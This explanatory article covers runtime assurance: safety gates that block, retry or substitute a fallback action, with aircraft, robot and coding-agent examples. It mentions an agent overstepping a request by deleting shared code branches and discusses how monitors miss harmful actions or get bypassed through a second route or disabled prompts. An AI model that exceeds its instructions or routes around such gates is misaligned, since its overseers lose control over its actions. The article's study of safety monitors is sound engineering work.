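# Runtime assurance that substitutes a safe action instead of blocking

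## What happens when a check fails: blocking, retrying or substituting

Runtime assurance (RTA) keeps a system safe by monitoring it while it runs and overriding it when necessary, instead of proving beforehand that every part of it behaves correctly. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) lists uses in road vehicles, walking robots, air traffic control and spacecraft. Developers now put similar checks around AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to run commands, edit files or buy things for a user. When a check fails in any of these systems, the right response depends on what the system controls.

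Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case in which a user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a search pattern and issued a command to delete the matches. The user may only have meant the copies on their own machine. Blocking this command does very little damage even if the check is wrong, because the branches stay where they are and there is time to find out what the user wanted.

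An aircraft in flight can't stop and wait after a check blocks a command. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its RTA system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up. If the system had only been able to block the pilot's steering commands, the jet would have crashed into the desert. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI agent can likewise cause an accident by refusing to steer a car that is heading fast for an obstacle.

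### The parts of a gate

A *gate* is a check that every proposed action must pass before it takes effect. The proposals come from the *learned component*, an unverified part such as a neural network or a language-model agent. In the F-16, a human pilot filled that role, and RTA treats any unverified source of commands in much the same way. The gate's *monitor* decides whether a proposal is acceptable, and the *fallback* is the action or controller that takes over when the monitor rejects one. A fallback is "verified" only if someone has proved it safe under stated assumptions. The Simplex architecture, a standard RTA design, connects these parts with a switch.

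Control engineers call the combination of a monitor, a fallback and a rule for intervening a *safety filter*. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, define it with three functions. Write x for the state of the system and u_task for the action that the learned component proposes. The fallback policy π_s takes the state and returns an action that keeps the system safe. The monitor Δ judges whether u_task preserves safety. The intervention scheme φ takes the state and the proposal and returns the action that the system will carry out. In the simplest scheme, a switch, that is:

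- u_task, if the monitor accepts it;
- π_s(x), if the monitor rejects it.

The learned component enters only through u_task, which is most of the appeal, because engineers would like to retrain or replace it without redoing the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) works out when they can. One of its assumptions, called "no bypass", is that the learned component has no other channel to the controls. If an operator switches the gate off, or an agent finds a second route to the same command, that assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

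### One rejected command, three responses

Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, gives the example of `rm -rf /tmp/build`, a command that deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. Suppose the monitor rejects this command.

*Blocking* means refusing the action and putting nothing in its place. The folder is kept, but the problem the agent was trying to solve remains. If old files in that folder are making the build fail, the build keeps failing until a person intervenes.

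With a *retry*, the gate refuses the action and lets the agent propose another. In the documentation's example, a script rejects the command, Claude Code shows the agent the reason, and the agent continues. The guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, follows the same loop. The rejected action never runs, the guard returns a short written explanation, and the agent proposes a revised action from the same state. Here the agent might propose a command that removes two stale files and leaves the rest alone. Retrying relies on the state staying the same while the agent thinks, as a folder on a disk usually does. It also gives the monitor another opportunity to let something harmful through, a risk that Wan and colleagues quantified.

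*Substitution* means running a fallback in place of the rejected action, without waiting for a new proposal. The gate might replace the deletion with a move to a holding area, from which someone can restore the folder. The build then continues as though the folder had been deleted. In Claude Code, the script that can deny a command can also rewrite it before it runs, which makes substitution possible. The move is only an illustration, and it would be a poor fallback if another program needed the folder in its original location.

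Substitution is the only one of the three responses that can work for the unconscious pilot's last command. Blocking the command leaves the aircraft in its dive, and a retry needs a pilot who is awake and several seconds that he does not have. In software all three are usually possible, so substitution has to improve on retrying, which developers already use widely, as well as on blocking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a check that blocks risky actions while the agent looks for another route.

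### What a false intervention costs

A *false intervention* occurs when the gate intervenes against an action that would have been safe. The opposite error is a missed detection, where the monitor passes a harmful action. Designers can usually reduce one by accepting more of the other. Anthropic reports such a tradeoff for the two-stage monitor in auto mode. The fast first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real commands and other tool calls from the company's staff. It also missed 6.6% of a separate set of real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. When a slower second stage re-examined the flagged actions, false interventions fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. The 17% figure is rough because it is based on only 52 actions.

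Rates well under one per cent still add up over a working day. Here is an example with invented numbers. A gate has a false-intervention rate of 0.5%, and an agent takes 200 harmless actions a day, each independent of the others. One action gets through undisturbed with probability 0.995, and all 200 do so with probability 0.995^200, about 0.37. The chance of at least one interruption is therefore

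1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63,

or about 63% on any given day. Over a five-day week it passes 99%. Anthropic's measured 0.4%, put through the same formula, gives about 55% a day. The first stage on its own would interrupt such a user 17 times a day on average.

The assumption that the monitor's errors are independent is doubtful. If a monitor is less accurate on one kind of command, its errors will cluster, and a user may have four days without errors followed by an afternoon of repeated false interventions. The average in the invented example would still be one false intervention a day. The formula doesn't measure whether people mind clustered errors more than evenly spaced ones.

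How much those interruptions matter depends on how they affect *availability*, the share of the time, or of the tasks, in which the system delivers the service its users want. Anthropic points out that even a 0.4% false-positive rate would be a serious usability problem in long tasks if every false positive killed the session. Because the agent receives the reason and tries again, a false positive normally leads to one retry. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a blocked task sits for thirty minutes before anyone notices, while a substituted action takes one minute to tidy up afterwards. At one false intervention a day, substitution cuts the daily loss from thirty minutes to one, even though the monitor is no more accurate.

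A gate that interrupts a lot of useful work creates *availability pressure*, the push to loosen it, switch it off or go around it. Claude Code, for example, has a setting that disables every permission prompt, and turning it on is a visible decision. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a less visible route. Guards that can only label an action safe or unsafe pass every uncertain case to the user, which trains users to approve alerts without much thought. The gate still runs, but the user's approval is then weak evidence that the action is safe.

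### The claim, and what it depends on

The argument for substitution is that it makes each false intervention less disruptive, so people have less reason to bypass the gate. Measuring lost time and unfinished tasks can show whether disruption falls, but people might still bypass the gate even if it does. Auto GCAS substitutes a manoeuvre, yet one pilot told researchers during its development that a single false activation would probably make pilots switch it off. That is one person's prediction, but it suggests that a substitution can be safe and still feel too disruptive to the pilot.

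Substitution works only if a safe fallback exists in the system's current state. A ground vehicle can usually brake to a stop. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest in their tutorial that it loiter in a safe circle. A *recoverable state* is one from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. In their example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has broken no rule yet, because it has not hit anything, but its state is not recoverable because no fallback can prevent the crash. For a car at distance d from a wall, moving at speed v, with brakes that can slow it at a rate a, the state is recoverable if v² ≤ 2ad. If a is 8 metres per second squared (an assumed figure for hard braking on a dry road), a car at 100 miles per hour needs about 125 metres to stop, so the monitor has to trigger the brakes while the car is still at least that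 far from the wall.

A theorem in *Human-AI Safety* (2024) holds for any fallback, however simple, as long as the monitor can accurately predict whether that fallback will succeed. A weaker fallback can recover from fewer states, so the gate has to step in sooner and more often.

The monitor must also act early enough for a substitute action to work, as an experiment by Pandya and colleagues shows. They had language-model agents steer a simulated car between obstacles, and they trained a version of LlamaGuard, an existing guard that can flag actions but has no recovery behaviour, to predict whether the very next action would end in a crash. With "stop" as its only response, this guard produced the lowest failure rate of any they tried. They note that this result is misleading, because the simulation ended as soon as the guard flagged an action. No more cars reached their destination with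 the guard than without it. They then paired the same guard with a recovery policy that reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way by itself, but the success rate still barely improved. The guard recognised a crash only one step ahead, when it was often too late to steer away.

Their own system, ReGuard, trains the monitor and the fallback together, and it had the highest success rate with every agent they tested. But its monitor overestimated the fallback's ability to recover. In a separate test, it caught only 56% of the actions from which the fallback then failed to recover. These results come from a small simulated world, but the timing problem does not depend on its details. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) calls for enough lead time to cover delays in sensing and switching, a justified recoverable region, and rules for handing control back.

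The earlier a gate steps in, the more false interventions it makes, because the learned component would more often have resolved the problem unaided. The designers of Auto GCAS used an experiment to decide how early was too early. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground at various angles and began to recover when they reached the limit of their own comfort. From the results, the designers set a threshold of 1.5 seconds. They did not consider an automatic recovery a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which pulling up would just scrape the ground.

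Lastly, the substitute has to be useful enough for people to tolerate it. Hobbs and colleagues mention a car whose only intervention is full braking, which would keep its passengers safe but annoy them. Wang and colleagues note that a plain switch can make a vehicle move erratically when the task controller keeps steering it towards the edge of the safe region, and that some filters avoid this by changing the command only as much as safety requires. The requirements for Auto GCAS were, in order, to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. With a software agent, tolerance probably depends on whether the user can finish the job with what the gate supplied. If an agent tries to send an invoice and the gate saves a draft instead, the user loses very little, provided someone checks the drafts folder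 before the payment is due.

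## The Simplex architecture and when it switches to the fallback

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s so that operators could install new control software while a system kept running, even though new software has bugs. Commercial parts made such upgrades harder because they keep a system affordable but leave its upgrades to the vendor (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, *Evolving dependable real-time systems*). Simplex lets operators run the new controller while a trusted one is ready to take over. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) set out an early version. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) demonstrated it on a machine that uses plasma to deposit material in semiconductor manufacturing.

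Sha's 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" turned the upgrade technique into a general design principle. Crenshaw (2008) summarises the principle as combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of the simple one and the features of the complex one.

Sha gives a software example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers can prove that Bubble Sort, a slow sorting program, is correct, but can prove nothing about a much faster program. They let the fast program rearrange the list through a small verified component that stops it from adding, changing or deleting items. A quick check then tests whether the list is in order. If the check fails, or the fast program runs out of time, Bubble Sort sorts the list. The output is always correct, and a failure of the fast program can only delay it.

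A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Sha instead checks the state that the command would produce. The monitor rejects a command if it might put the system in a state from which the simple fallback controller cannot stabilise it, and accepts everything else. Bad commands can still get through, but only if the fallback can recover from them. Sha cites the Boeing 777, whose secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The newer, more complex controller should fly the aircraft only in conditions that the secondary one could also handle.

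Engineers still propose the Simplex design for new systems. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) set out a research agenda for vehicles and robots that use large AI models. Their plan includes a Simplex layer, which they have not tested.

### One control cycle

Papers on Simplex call the learned component the "advanced controller", the fallback the "baseline controller" and the monitor the "decision module". They work together in short cycles, often a small fraction of a second long:

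1. Sensors measure the current state.
2. The learned component proposes an action.
3. The monitor predicts the state at the end of the cycle if the proposed action runs.
4. The monitor tests whether the fallback could still keep the system safe from that predicted state.
5. If it could, the gate carries out the proposed action. Otherwise the gate carries out the fallback's action.
6. Once the fallback has control, the monitor tests in each later cycle whether to give control back.

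### The recoverable set and the switching condition

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define step 4 formally. Write s for the current state and a for the proposed action. The function f predicts the next state, so f(s, a) is where the system will be after one cycle. The fallback is a rule β that gives an action β(s) for each state, and U is the set of unsafe states. The recoverable set R is the largest set of states with these properties:

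- no state in R belongs to U;
- if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R.

From any state in R, the fallback can run for ever without reaching an unsafe state. The switching condition is:

switch to the fallback if f(s, a) is not in R.

Safety follows by induction. Suppose the system is in R at the start of a cycle. If the monitor accepts the action, the next state is in R, because the monitor checked this. If the monitor rejects the action, the fallback runs from a state in R, so the next state is again in R by definition. A very poor learned component can keep the fallback running indefinitely, but it cannot cause an accident as long as f is accurate and the fallback behaves as β specifies.

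Engineers rarely know R exactly, so they use a smaller set that they can prove lies inside it. The monitor then rejects some actions from which the fallback could have recovered, but these false interventions don't weaken the safety argument. Phan and colleagues list several ways to do the test. The monitor can shrink R by the furthest that any action could move the system in one cycle, and switch to the fallback whenever the current state is outside the shrunken set. It can also simulate the proposed action for one cycle. If the outcome is uncertain, it can compute every state the system might reach and check them all.

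A Lyapunov function gives a convenient version of the test when the fallback steers the system towards a resting point, such as a balanced pole. It is a function V(x) that is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else, and that falls for as long as the fallback is in control. Because V only falls, a system that starts with V below some limit stays below it. Engineers often choose

V(x) = xᵀPx,

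where x measures how far the system is from the resting point and P is a symmetric matrix that makes V positive. The states with V(x) < 1 then form an ellipsoid. Engineers choose P to make the ellipsoid as large as possible without including any state that is unsafe or from which the fallback cannot return. If u is the proposed command, the gate switches when V(f(x, u)) ≥ 1.

In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) used such an ellipsoid for a Furuta pendulum, a pole that balances on the end of a rotating arm. Its state is two angles and two speeds of rotation. Their processor computed V in less than 0.4 microseconds.

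### A vehicle approaching a wall

Suppose a vehicle is driving towards a wall at 20 m/s, and its monitor runs a test every 0.1 seconds. The fallback brakes at 5 m/s², so the vehicle needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. At 41 metres from the wall, its state is still recoverable, so a monitor that tested only the current state would let the learned component act for another 0.1 seconds.

In that tenth of a second, the worst available command accelerates the vehicle at 3 m/s². The vehicle travels 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 2.015 metres and reaches 20.3 m/s. It now needs 20.3²/10 = 41.2 metres to stop and has only 39.0. The fallback brakes as hard as it can and the vehicle still hits the wall at about 4.7 m/s. To prevent this, the test has to cover the state after the next action. The gate must switch when the distance falls below

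2.015 + 20.3²/10 = 43.2 metres.

If engineers have verified the brakes only at 4 m/s², the same calculation gives 2.015 + 20.3²/8 = 53.5 metres. The table also lists the distances for milder commands, which matter if the monitor tests the proposed command instead of assuming the worst case.

| Command in the next 0.1 s | Braking verified at 5 m/s² | Braking verified at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 43.2 m | 53.5 m |
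| Hold speed | 42.0 m | 52.0 m |
| Brake at 4 m/s² | 40.4 m | 50.0 m |

Checking the actual proposed action gains at most about three metres here, while the better fallback gains ten. Ten metres is half a second at 20 m/s, so the gate intervenes half a second sooner with the weaker fallback. If the brakes can already deliver 5 m/s² but nobody has proved it, testing them more thoroughly would reduce false interventions without any change to the brakes, the monitor or the learned component.

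Overestimating the brakes is dangerous, though. If the gate assumes 5 m/s² and worn brakes deliver 4, a vehicle that gets the worst command 43.2 metres from the wall will hit it at about 9 m/s. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out that a physical failure can change how a system responds, so that the original Simplex design no longer works, and they propose a modified architecture for such cases.

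### Giving control back

In the original Simplex, an unrecoverable proposal switched the learned component off until someone turned it back on, as Phan and colleagues note. This is safe, but a single false intervention can leave the user without the better controller for the rest of the job.

Returning control as soon as the switching condition stops holding causes a different problem. If the vehicle is at 43 metres with the 5 m/s² fallback, and the monitor always assumes the worst command, the fallback brakes for three cycles and slows the vehicle to 18.5 m/s. The test then passes by less than two centimetres, so the learned component gets control back and accelerates. One cycle later the fallback has to brake again, so passengers feel the vehicle brake, accelerate and brake within half a second.

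The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, where the condition for returning control to the learned component is stricter than the condition for letting it keep control. Phan and colleagues require that control return only in states where no possible action would trigger a switch. They suggest simulating the learned component for several cycles and returning control only if it triggers no switch in that time. A simpler method is to wait until the system is some distance from the switching boundary.

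They used the simpler method for a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At that speed, the fallback takes over if the next step would leave the rover less than 0.41 metres from an obstacle. The learned component regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which guarantees it at least four further steps without a switch. Nesti and colleagues also used separate thresholds for their pendulum. The fallback takes over when V reaches 1 and keeps control until V drops below 0.1.

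A strict return rule reduces availability because it leaves the user with the fallback for longer. The return rule doesn't affect safety, since the switching test runs in every cycle. The fallback also has to be able to reach a state where control can return. A rover whose fallback only brakes could stay stopped 0.3 metres from a rock indefinitely. In Phan and colleagues' design, the fallback stops the rover, turns it to a random safe heading and drives it until the monitor returns control.

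### Black-Box Simplex: checking a recovery plan at run time

The designs described so far need a fallback already proved safe. There is a standard method for constructing one for linear systems with linear limits, but not for most other systems, and many good controllers are too complicated to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement for cyber-physical systems (CPS), in which software controls physical equipment. Its monitor checks one specific recovery plan in each cycle, so nobody has to prove that the fallback works from every state.

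A plan is a list of commands. It is "permanently safe" if every state along it is acceptable and stays acceptable when the last command repeats for ever. The monitor always holds one such plan in storage. In each cycle:

1. The learned component proposes a command.
2. The baseline controller, which may itself be faulty, builds a plan that starts with this command and continues with a recovery.
3. The monitor simulates the whole plan. If the plan is permanently safe, it replaces the stored one.
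4. The gate carries out the first command of the stored plan and keeps the rest.

If the new plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the gate carries out the next command of the old plan.

The proof is again by induction. The system starts with a permanently safe plan, such as robots standing still or aircraft flying in separate circles. In each later cycle, the monitor either replaces the stored plan with another permanently safe one or keeps what remains of it, which is still permanently safe. The stored plan is therefore always safe to follow, whatever the two controllers propose. The proof assumes a correct monitor and an accurate model of the system.

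The same proof would also hold for a useless monitor that rejected every new plan. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, on what they call transparency. If every command from the learned component is recoverable, the baseline controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan, then the learned component stays in control throughout. Real planners don't fully meet these conditions, so experiments are needed to measure how often the monitor intervenes.

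*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, by Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, tests the design on simulated robots that start around a circle and have to cross to the opposite side without colliding. In one run with seven robots, the baseline controller proposed a plan in which two paths crossed. The monitor rejected it, and the stored plan kept the robots apart. In another run, the monitor rejected ten plans, but all twelve robots reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the minimum of 1.7.

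That second run seems to have been lucky. Averaged over twenty runs, only 8.3% of the robots in groups of twelve arrived, and none did in groups of thirteen or more. One risky pair was enough to switch the whole group back to the stored plan, which pushed the robots out of the circle. The learned component then regained control for a few steps and lost it again, over and over. The gate substituted a safe action every time, but the group made no progress. The researchers compare this to a livelock, a state in which a system stays busy without getting closer to its goal.

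The researchers fixed much of this by changing how many robots the monitor overrides. The improved monitor starts from the new plan and switches one robot at a time back to the stored plan, checking after each change, until the combined plan is safe. With this "command blending", the share of robots that arrived was 99.2% for groups of twelve, 93.9% for groups of thirteen and 59.1% for groups of sixteen. Blending takes more computation because the monitor may have to run several checks in one cycle.

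The other test of Black-Box Simplex used simulated F-16s flying towards each other at 807 feet per second. In place of a learned component, a simple autopilot steered each aircraft straight towards the far side of a circle. The baseline controller used neural networks that approximate a collision-avoidance system for drones, which was designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass 175 feet apart, well under the 500 feet that defines a near mid-air collision. Black-Box Simplex, with a separation limit of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With fifteen aircraft, the closest approach was 1,500.5 feet, and the aircraft formed a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

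The four-aircraft test is more informative about unnecessary interventions. Both versions were safe, but the networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them come as close as 1,600 feet and disturbed their straight paths much less.

Computing time could be a problem outside a simulation. The researchers' laptop simulates one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. If it simulates fifteen aircraft one after another, it can cover only about seven seconds of flight in each two-second decision period. The aircraft would need nearly two minutes to cross the 90,000-foot circle. Faster code or more processors would help. When the check runs out of time, the gate stays safe by following the stored plan, but overrides the learned component more often.

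### Neural Simplex: learning from each switch

Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex Architecture reduces interventions by training the learned component while the fallback is in control. The learned component keeps proposing actions, and the system simulates each one for one step without carrying it out. A proposal that would lead to an unrecoverable state receives a large penalty, and a good one receives a reward for progress. When the learned component regains control, it should be less likely to repeat its mistake.

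The rover ran from 10,000 random starting points, and the fallback had to take over in 456 of the runs. This produced 70,974 training updates. A separate test ran the learned component by itself from another 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, it made an unrecoverable proposal in 100 of these runs and reached its target in 865. After retraining, these numbers were 8 and 970. Three million more steps of ordinary training helped less, probably because the updates during switches concentrate on situations the rover gets wrong. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, though, so the test doesn't measure how well the improvement carries over to new terrain.

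A second experiment simulated an artificial pancreas, a device that delivers insulin to people with diabetes. The fallback turns off the insulin pump. The researchers deliberately undertrained the learned controller, and the fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. This is evidence that the method works, but because the controller started out so poor, it is weaker evidence of how much the method would help a well-trained one.

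In a separate experiment with a simulated pendulum, the researchers replaced each unrecoverable proposal with the fallback's action and trained controllers on the replacements. These controllers made an unrecoverable proposal in all 1,000 test runs, usually within about fifteen steps. Controllers penalized for their own unrecoverable proposals made none in 1,000 runs of 500 steps each. The likely reason is that a controller trained on replacements never learns that its own action was bad. A developer who adds a substituting gate should therefore record the original proposals.

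The learned component gets a penalty only for actions that the monitor catches. In these simulations the monitor had an accurate model of the system. If a monitor misses some dangerous actions, retraining could make those actions more common.

### Nesti and colleagues' tests on real hardware

Nesti and colleagues (2026) built a Simplex system for a physical pendulum and a four-wheeled rover. They were as concerned with faults and attacks as with bad decisions. Neural networks usually run on large operating systems such as Linux, which have unpredictable delays and many places for an attacker to get in. They therefore used a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. The neural network runs in one virtual machine, and the monitor and fallback run in the other, which also controls the motors. An attacker who takes over the neural network's machine still has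 to send every command through the monitor.

The pendulum needs a new command every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest round trip through the neural network took 3.976 milliseconds, leaving a margin of only 0.024 milliseconds. The monitor also switches to the fallback if no fresh command arrives in time. In a demonstration, someone pushed the pendulum, and the pole began to lose its balance while the neural network was in control. The monitor switched to the fallback, which brought the pole back near upright, and the neural network then resumed control.

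Their monitor tests only the pendulum's current state. The researchers acknowledge that guaranteeing stability requires predicting the state one step ahead, as in the wall example. They left the prediction out because computing time was short and their ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable set. They report that the problem this could cause never occurred in extensive experiments. They also varied the model's parameters by 5% and found no point on the ellipsoid's edge from which the fallback would fail. These checks are reassuring, but they don't prove stability as a full Simplex design would.

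The rover drove down a 20-metre corridor with two turns. Its gate defines zones around obstacles. In the outer zones, the gate caps the speed at 1.5 m/s and then, closer in, at 1 m/s, which alters the command instead of replacing it. In the innermost zone, it stops the rover, and a person has to approve the restart. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the gate triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. The researchers also simulated an attack by doubling the neural network's speed commands. The rover weaved more than usual, but the gate capped its speed near the walls, and the rover reached the end of the corridor without stopping.

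The researchers made the side zones smaller than the front ones because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many false stops. Availability pressure therefore affected the design before the rover had any users. They justify the smaller zones partly by the neural network's speed limit of 1 m/s, but that limit is part of the unverified component, and the simulated attack raised it to 2 m/s. The rover still finished the run, but one successful run is weak evidence that the side zones are large enough at that speed.

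## What ASTM F3269 asks of a run-time assurance system

ASTM International's voluntary standard F3269 turns the Simplex design into requirements for aircraft makers. A manufacturer can cite its compliance with F3269 when it argues for an aircraft's approval, but the aviation authority may not accept that argument.

### From unmanned aircraft to aircraft systems in general

The first edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), applied to unmanned aircraft. ASTM calls the component that RTA supervises a *complex function*. In 2017 this meant unpredictable software, such as machine learning, that a manufacturer could not reasonably get through conventional certification. The edition also said that manufacturers should minimise nuisance triggers, because false alarms "undermine user confidence in the system", and that if the fallback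 takes over repeatedly in one mission, the complex function may not be working properly.

The second edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), no longer mentions flight or unmanned aircraft in its title. The committee still intended it mainly for unmanned aircraft, but the text now allows for crewed aircraft and ground systems. A complex function can be any hardware or software that has not gone through accepted aerospace design assurance, even if its behavior is predictable. For example, a car part with a long service record qualifies if it lacks the required aviation documentation.

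In the 2017 text, the monitor only tracked the state of the aircraft. In the revision, it can also check the complex function's proposed actions. The revision also aims to let manufacturers upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. Simplex had a similar purpose in the 1990s.

ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active. As of June 2026, the document history for ASTM F3269 showed only these two editions.

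### What each part has to do

ASTM writes "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. It requires the designer to develop every part of the gate to the assurance level that the aircraft's specification sets, following a safety assessment. A part is "assured" if there is enough evidence that its developers met an acceptable level of rigour. Aviation grades this rigour, and the strictest level, A, applies where a failure could be catastrophic.

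Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues give a more specific rule in *ASTM F3269*, a paper they wrote in 2021 while ASTM's committees were voting on a draft of the standard. One of them chaired the working group and another worked for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. They write that the gate needs the same level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. If a neural network does a level A job, the monitor, the switch and the fallback all need level A. The standard's own requirements don't state this rule.

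The complex function needs no assurance, and ASTM allows a person to perform it, as the F-16's pilot did. A person can also be the fallback. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a machine-learning autopilot with an automatic fallback. The pilot is a second fallback and can disengage the autopilot or take the controls. How reliable the pilot is as a fallback depends on how much time the emergency leaves to respond.

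Even a well-built monitor makes bad decisions if its data are wrong. ASTM therefore requires an *input manager*, which checks data before the monitor or the fallback uses them. It must reject or flag impossible values, such as a compass heading outside 0 to 360 degrees, and check whether independent measurements agree with each other and with known models of behaviour. If an aircraft is flying west and its compass reads 90 degrees, the value passes the range check, but a comparison with the aircraft's recent positions could expose the error.

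In the 2021 draft, the complex function's output went straight to the monitor. Nagarajan and colleagues report that the working group was still debating this design. The final edition sends the output through the input manager first, which helps protect the monitor from corrupt data.

The monitor has to evaluate the system continuously and select exactly one source of commands at a time. Designers may combine several monitors that work in different ways, but because these can disagree, ASTM requires an arbitrator to decide which source gets control. The switch takes instructions only from the monitor and passes on commands from one source, without gaps. The designer has to ensure that changing sources doesn't cause a harmful jolt.

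A fallback, or "recovery function" in ASTM's terms, has to be ready when the monitor selects it. If there are several, the monitor needs a priority scheme for choosing among those that are working and suit the situation, and it must be able to switch between them. ASTM suggests choosing the fallback with the lowest-risk outcome but leaves the scheme to the designer. A delivery drone might first try to fly home, land where it is if it can't get there, and release a parachute only as a last resort.

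A fallback that cannot deliver its output only "should" notify the monitor, even though this provision appears in a list of requirements. A separate requirement to detect and handle failed parts covers much of this small gap in the wording.

### Boundaries, coverage and timing

ASTM F3269 requires two boundaries. The outer one, the "predefined bounds", marks the limits of safe operation, and crossing it counts as a failure of the RTA system. The inner one is the monitor's trigger threshold. The fallback is in control in the recovery region between them. The standard gives no formula for the threshold, so a designer could use the Simplex switching condition or another method.

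*Coverage* is the set of conditions in which the gate can do its job. For each fallback i, the designer works out the set D_RFi of operating points at which that fallback can keep the system safe or restore the lost function. For each monitor j, the set D_Mj contains the points at which it can detect misbehaviour. The coverage is then

D_RTA = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …).

At every point, at least one monitor and at least one fallback have to work. Suppose a drone is meant to fly at up to 100 metres. One monitor relies on satellite positioning and works above 30 metres, where buildings don't block the signal. Another uses a camera and works below 50 metres, so together they cover every height. The fallbacks are a parachute, which needs at least 40 metres to open, and an automatic landing, which engineers have verified only up to 25 metres. The drone therefore has no verified fallback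 between 25 and 40 metres.

ASTM requires the designer to ensure that the system operates only within its coverage, so this drone can't climb through the gap to the heights above it. Nagarajan and colleagues say the designer can either develop a new monitor or fallback for the gap or forbid operation there. For this drone, the simplest remedy might be to verify the landing up to 40 metres.

The formula can overstate coverage because it tests monitors and fallbacks separately. If, at 60 metres, the parachute has to open within one second of a fault but the satellite monitor takes two seconds to detect it, the formula still counts that height as covered. A separate requirement addresses this problem by making the designer quantify every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

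The 2017 edition divided that time into four parts: the delay in processing sensor data, the delay while the monitor decides, the delay before the fallback begins to act, and the time the manoeuvre takes. ASTM removed these parts from the definitions in 2021, but they are still useful for calculations. For example, suppose a drone flies at 20 metres per second towards a boundary it must not cross. If the three delays add up to 0.5 seconds and the turn takes 2 seconds, the drone covers at most 20 × 2.5 = 50 metres, so a threshold 50 metres inside the boundary is enough, before any safety margin.

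A second fallback also needs time. If the monitor needs one second to notice that the first turn has failed and start an equally fast alternative, the threshold has to be 20 × 3.5 = 70 metres from the boundary. With the threshold at 50 metres, the second fallback might act too late. The extra 20 metres will also cause more false interventions on flights where nothing goes wrong.

### Availability is only a recommendation

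The requirements in F3269 are mostly about safety. ASTM covers false interventions under "best practices", where it recommends that the designer set the threshold so that the false alarm rate is acceptable and that the system's specification state that rate. ASTM also recommends designing the fallback so that the complex function can resume, and preventing frequent switching back and forth.

The monitor must aim to return control to the complex function "if possible". But in one of the standard's four operating scenarios, the fallback keeps control because it can't restore normal operation or because the complex function keeps misbehaving. ASTM classes this as safe operation. A gate that took control in the first minute of every flight and never gave it back could therefore meet the safety requirements, although operators would soon want to remove it. The 2021 recommendation on false alarms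 also omits the 2017 edition's point about user confidence. A customer who cares about availability should insist that the specification include a maximum false alarm rate, so that engineers have to verify it.

### The argument for leaving the complex function unassured

In conventional certification, developers show that software meets its requirements and does nothing else. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, explains why this fails for a neural network: nobody can trace its code back to particular requirements, and the usual measures of test coverage don't reveal unintended behaviour. RTA replaces that evidence with an argument about the parts around the network:

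1. A safety assessment identifies the hazards that a failure of the complex function could cause.
2. The designer sets bounds that exclude those hazards.
3. An assured monitor detects when the system is about to leave the bounds.
4. An assured fallback keeps it inside them.
5. Within the coverage, a failure of the complex function therefore can't cause any of the hazards identified in step 1.

Run-time assurance moves the design effort from one large component to several small ones, which helps only if the small ones are easier to verify. Cofer lists this as a potential problem. A monitor for a height limit can be little more than an altimeter and a comparison, but a monitor for a network that finds the runway in a camera image needs a separate, trustworthy source for the runway's position.

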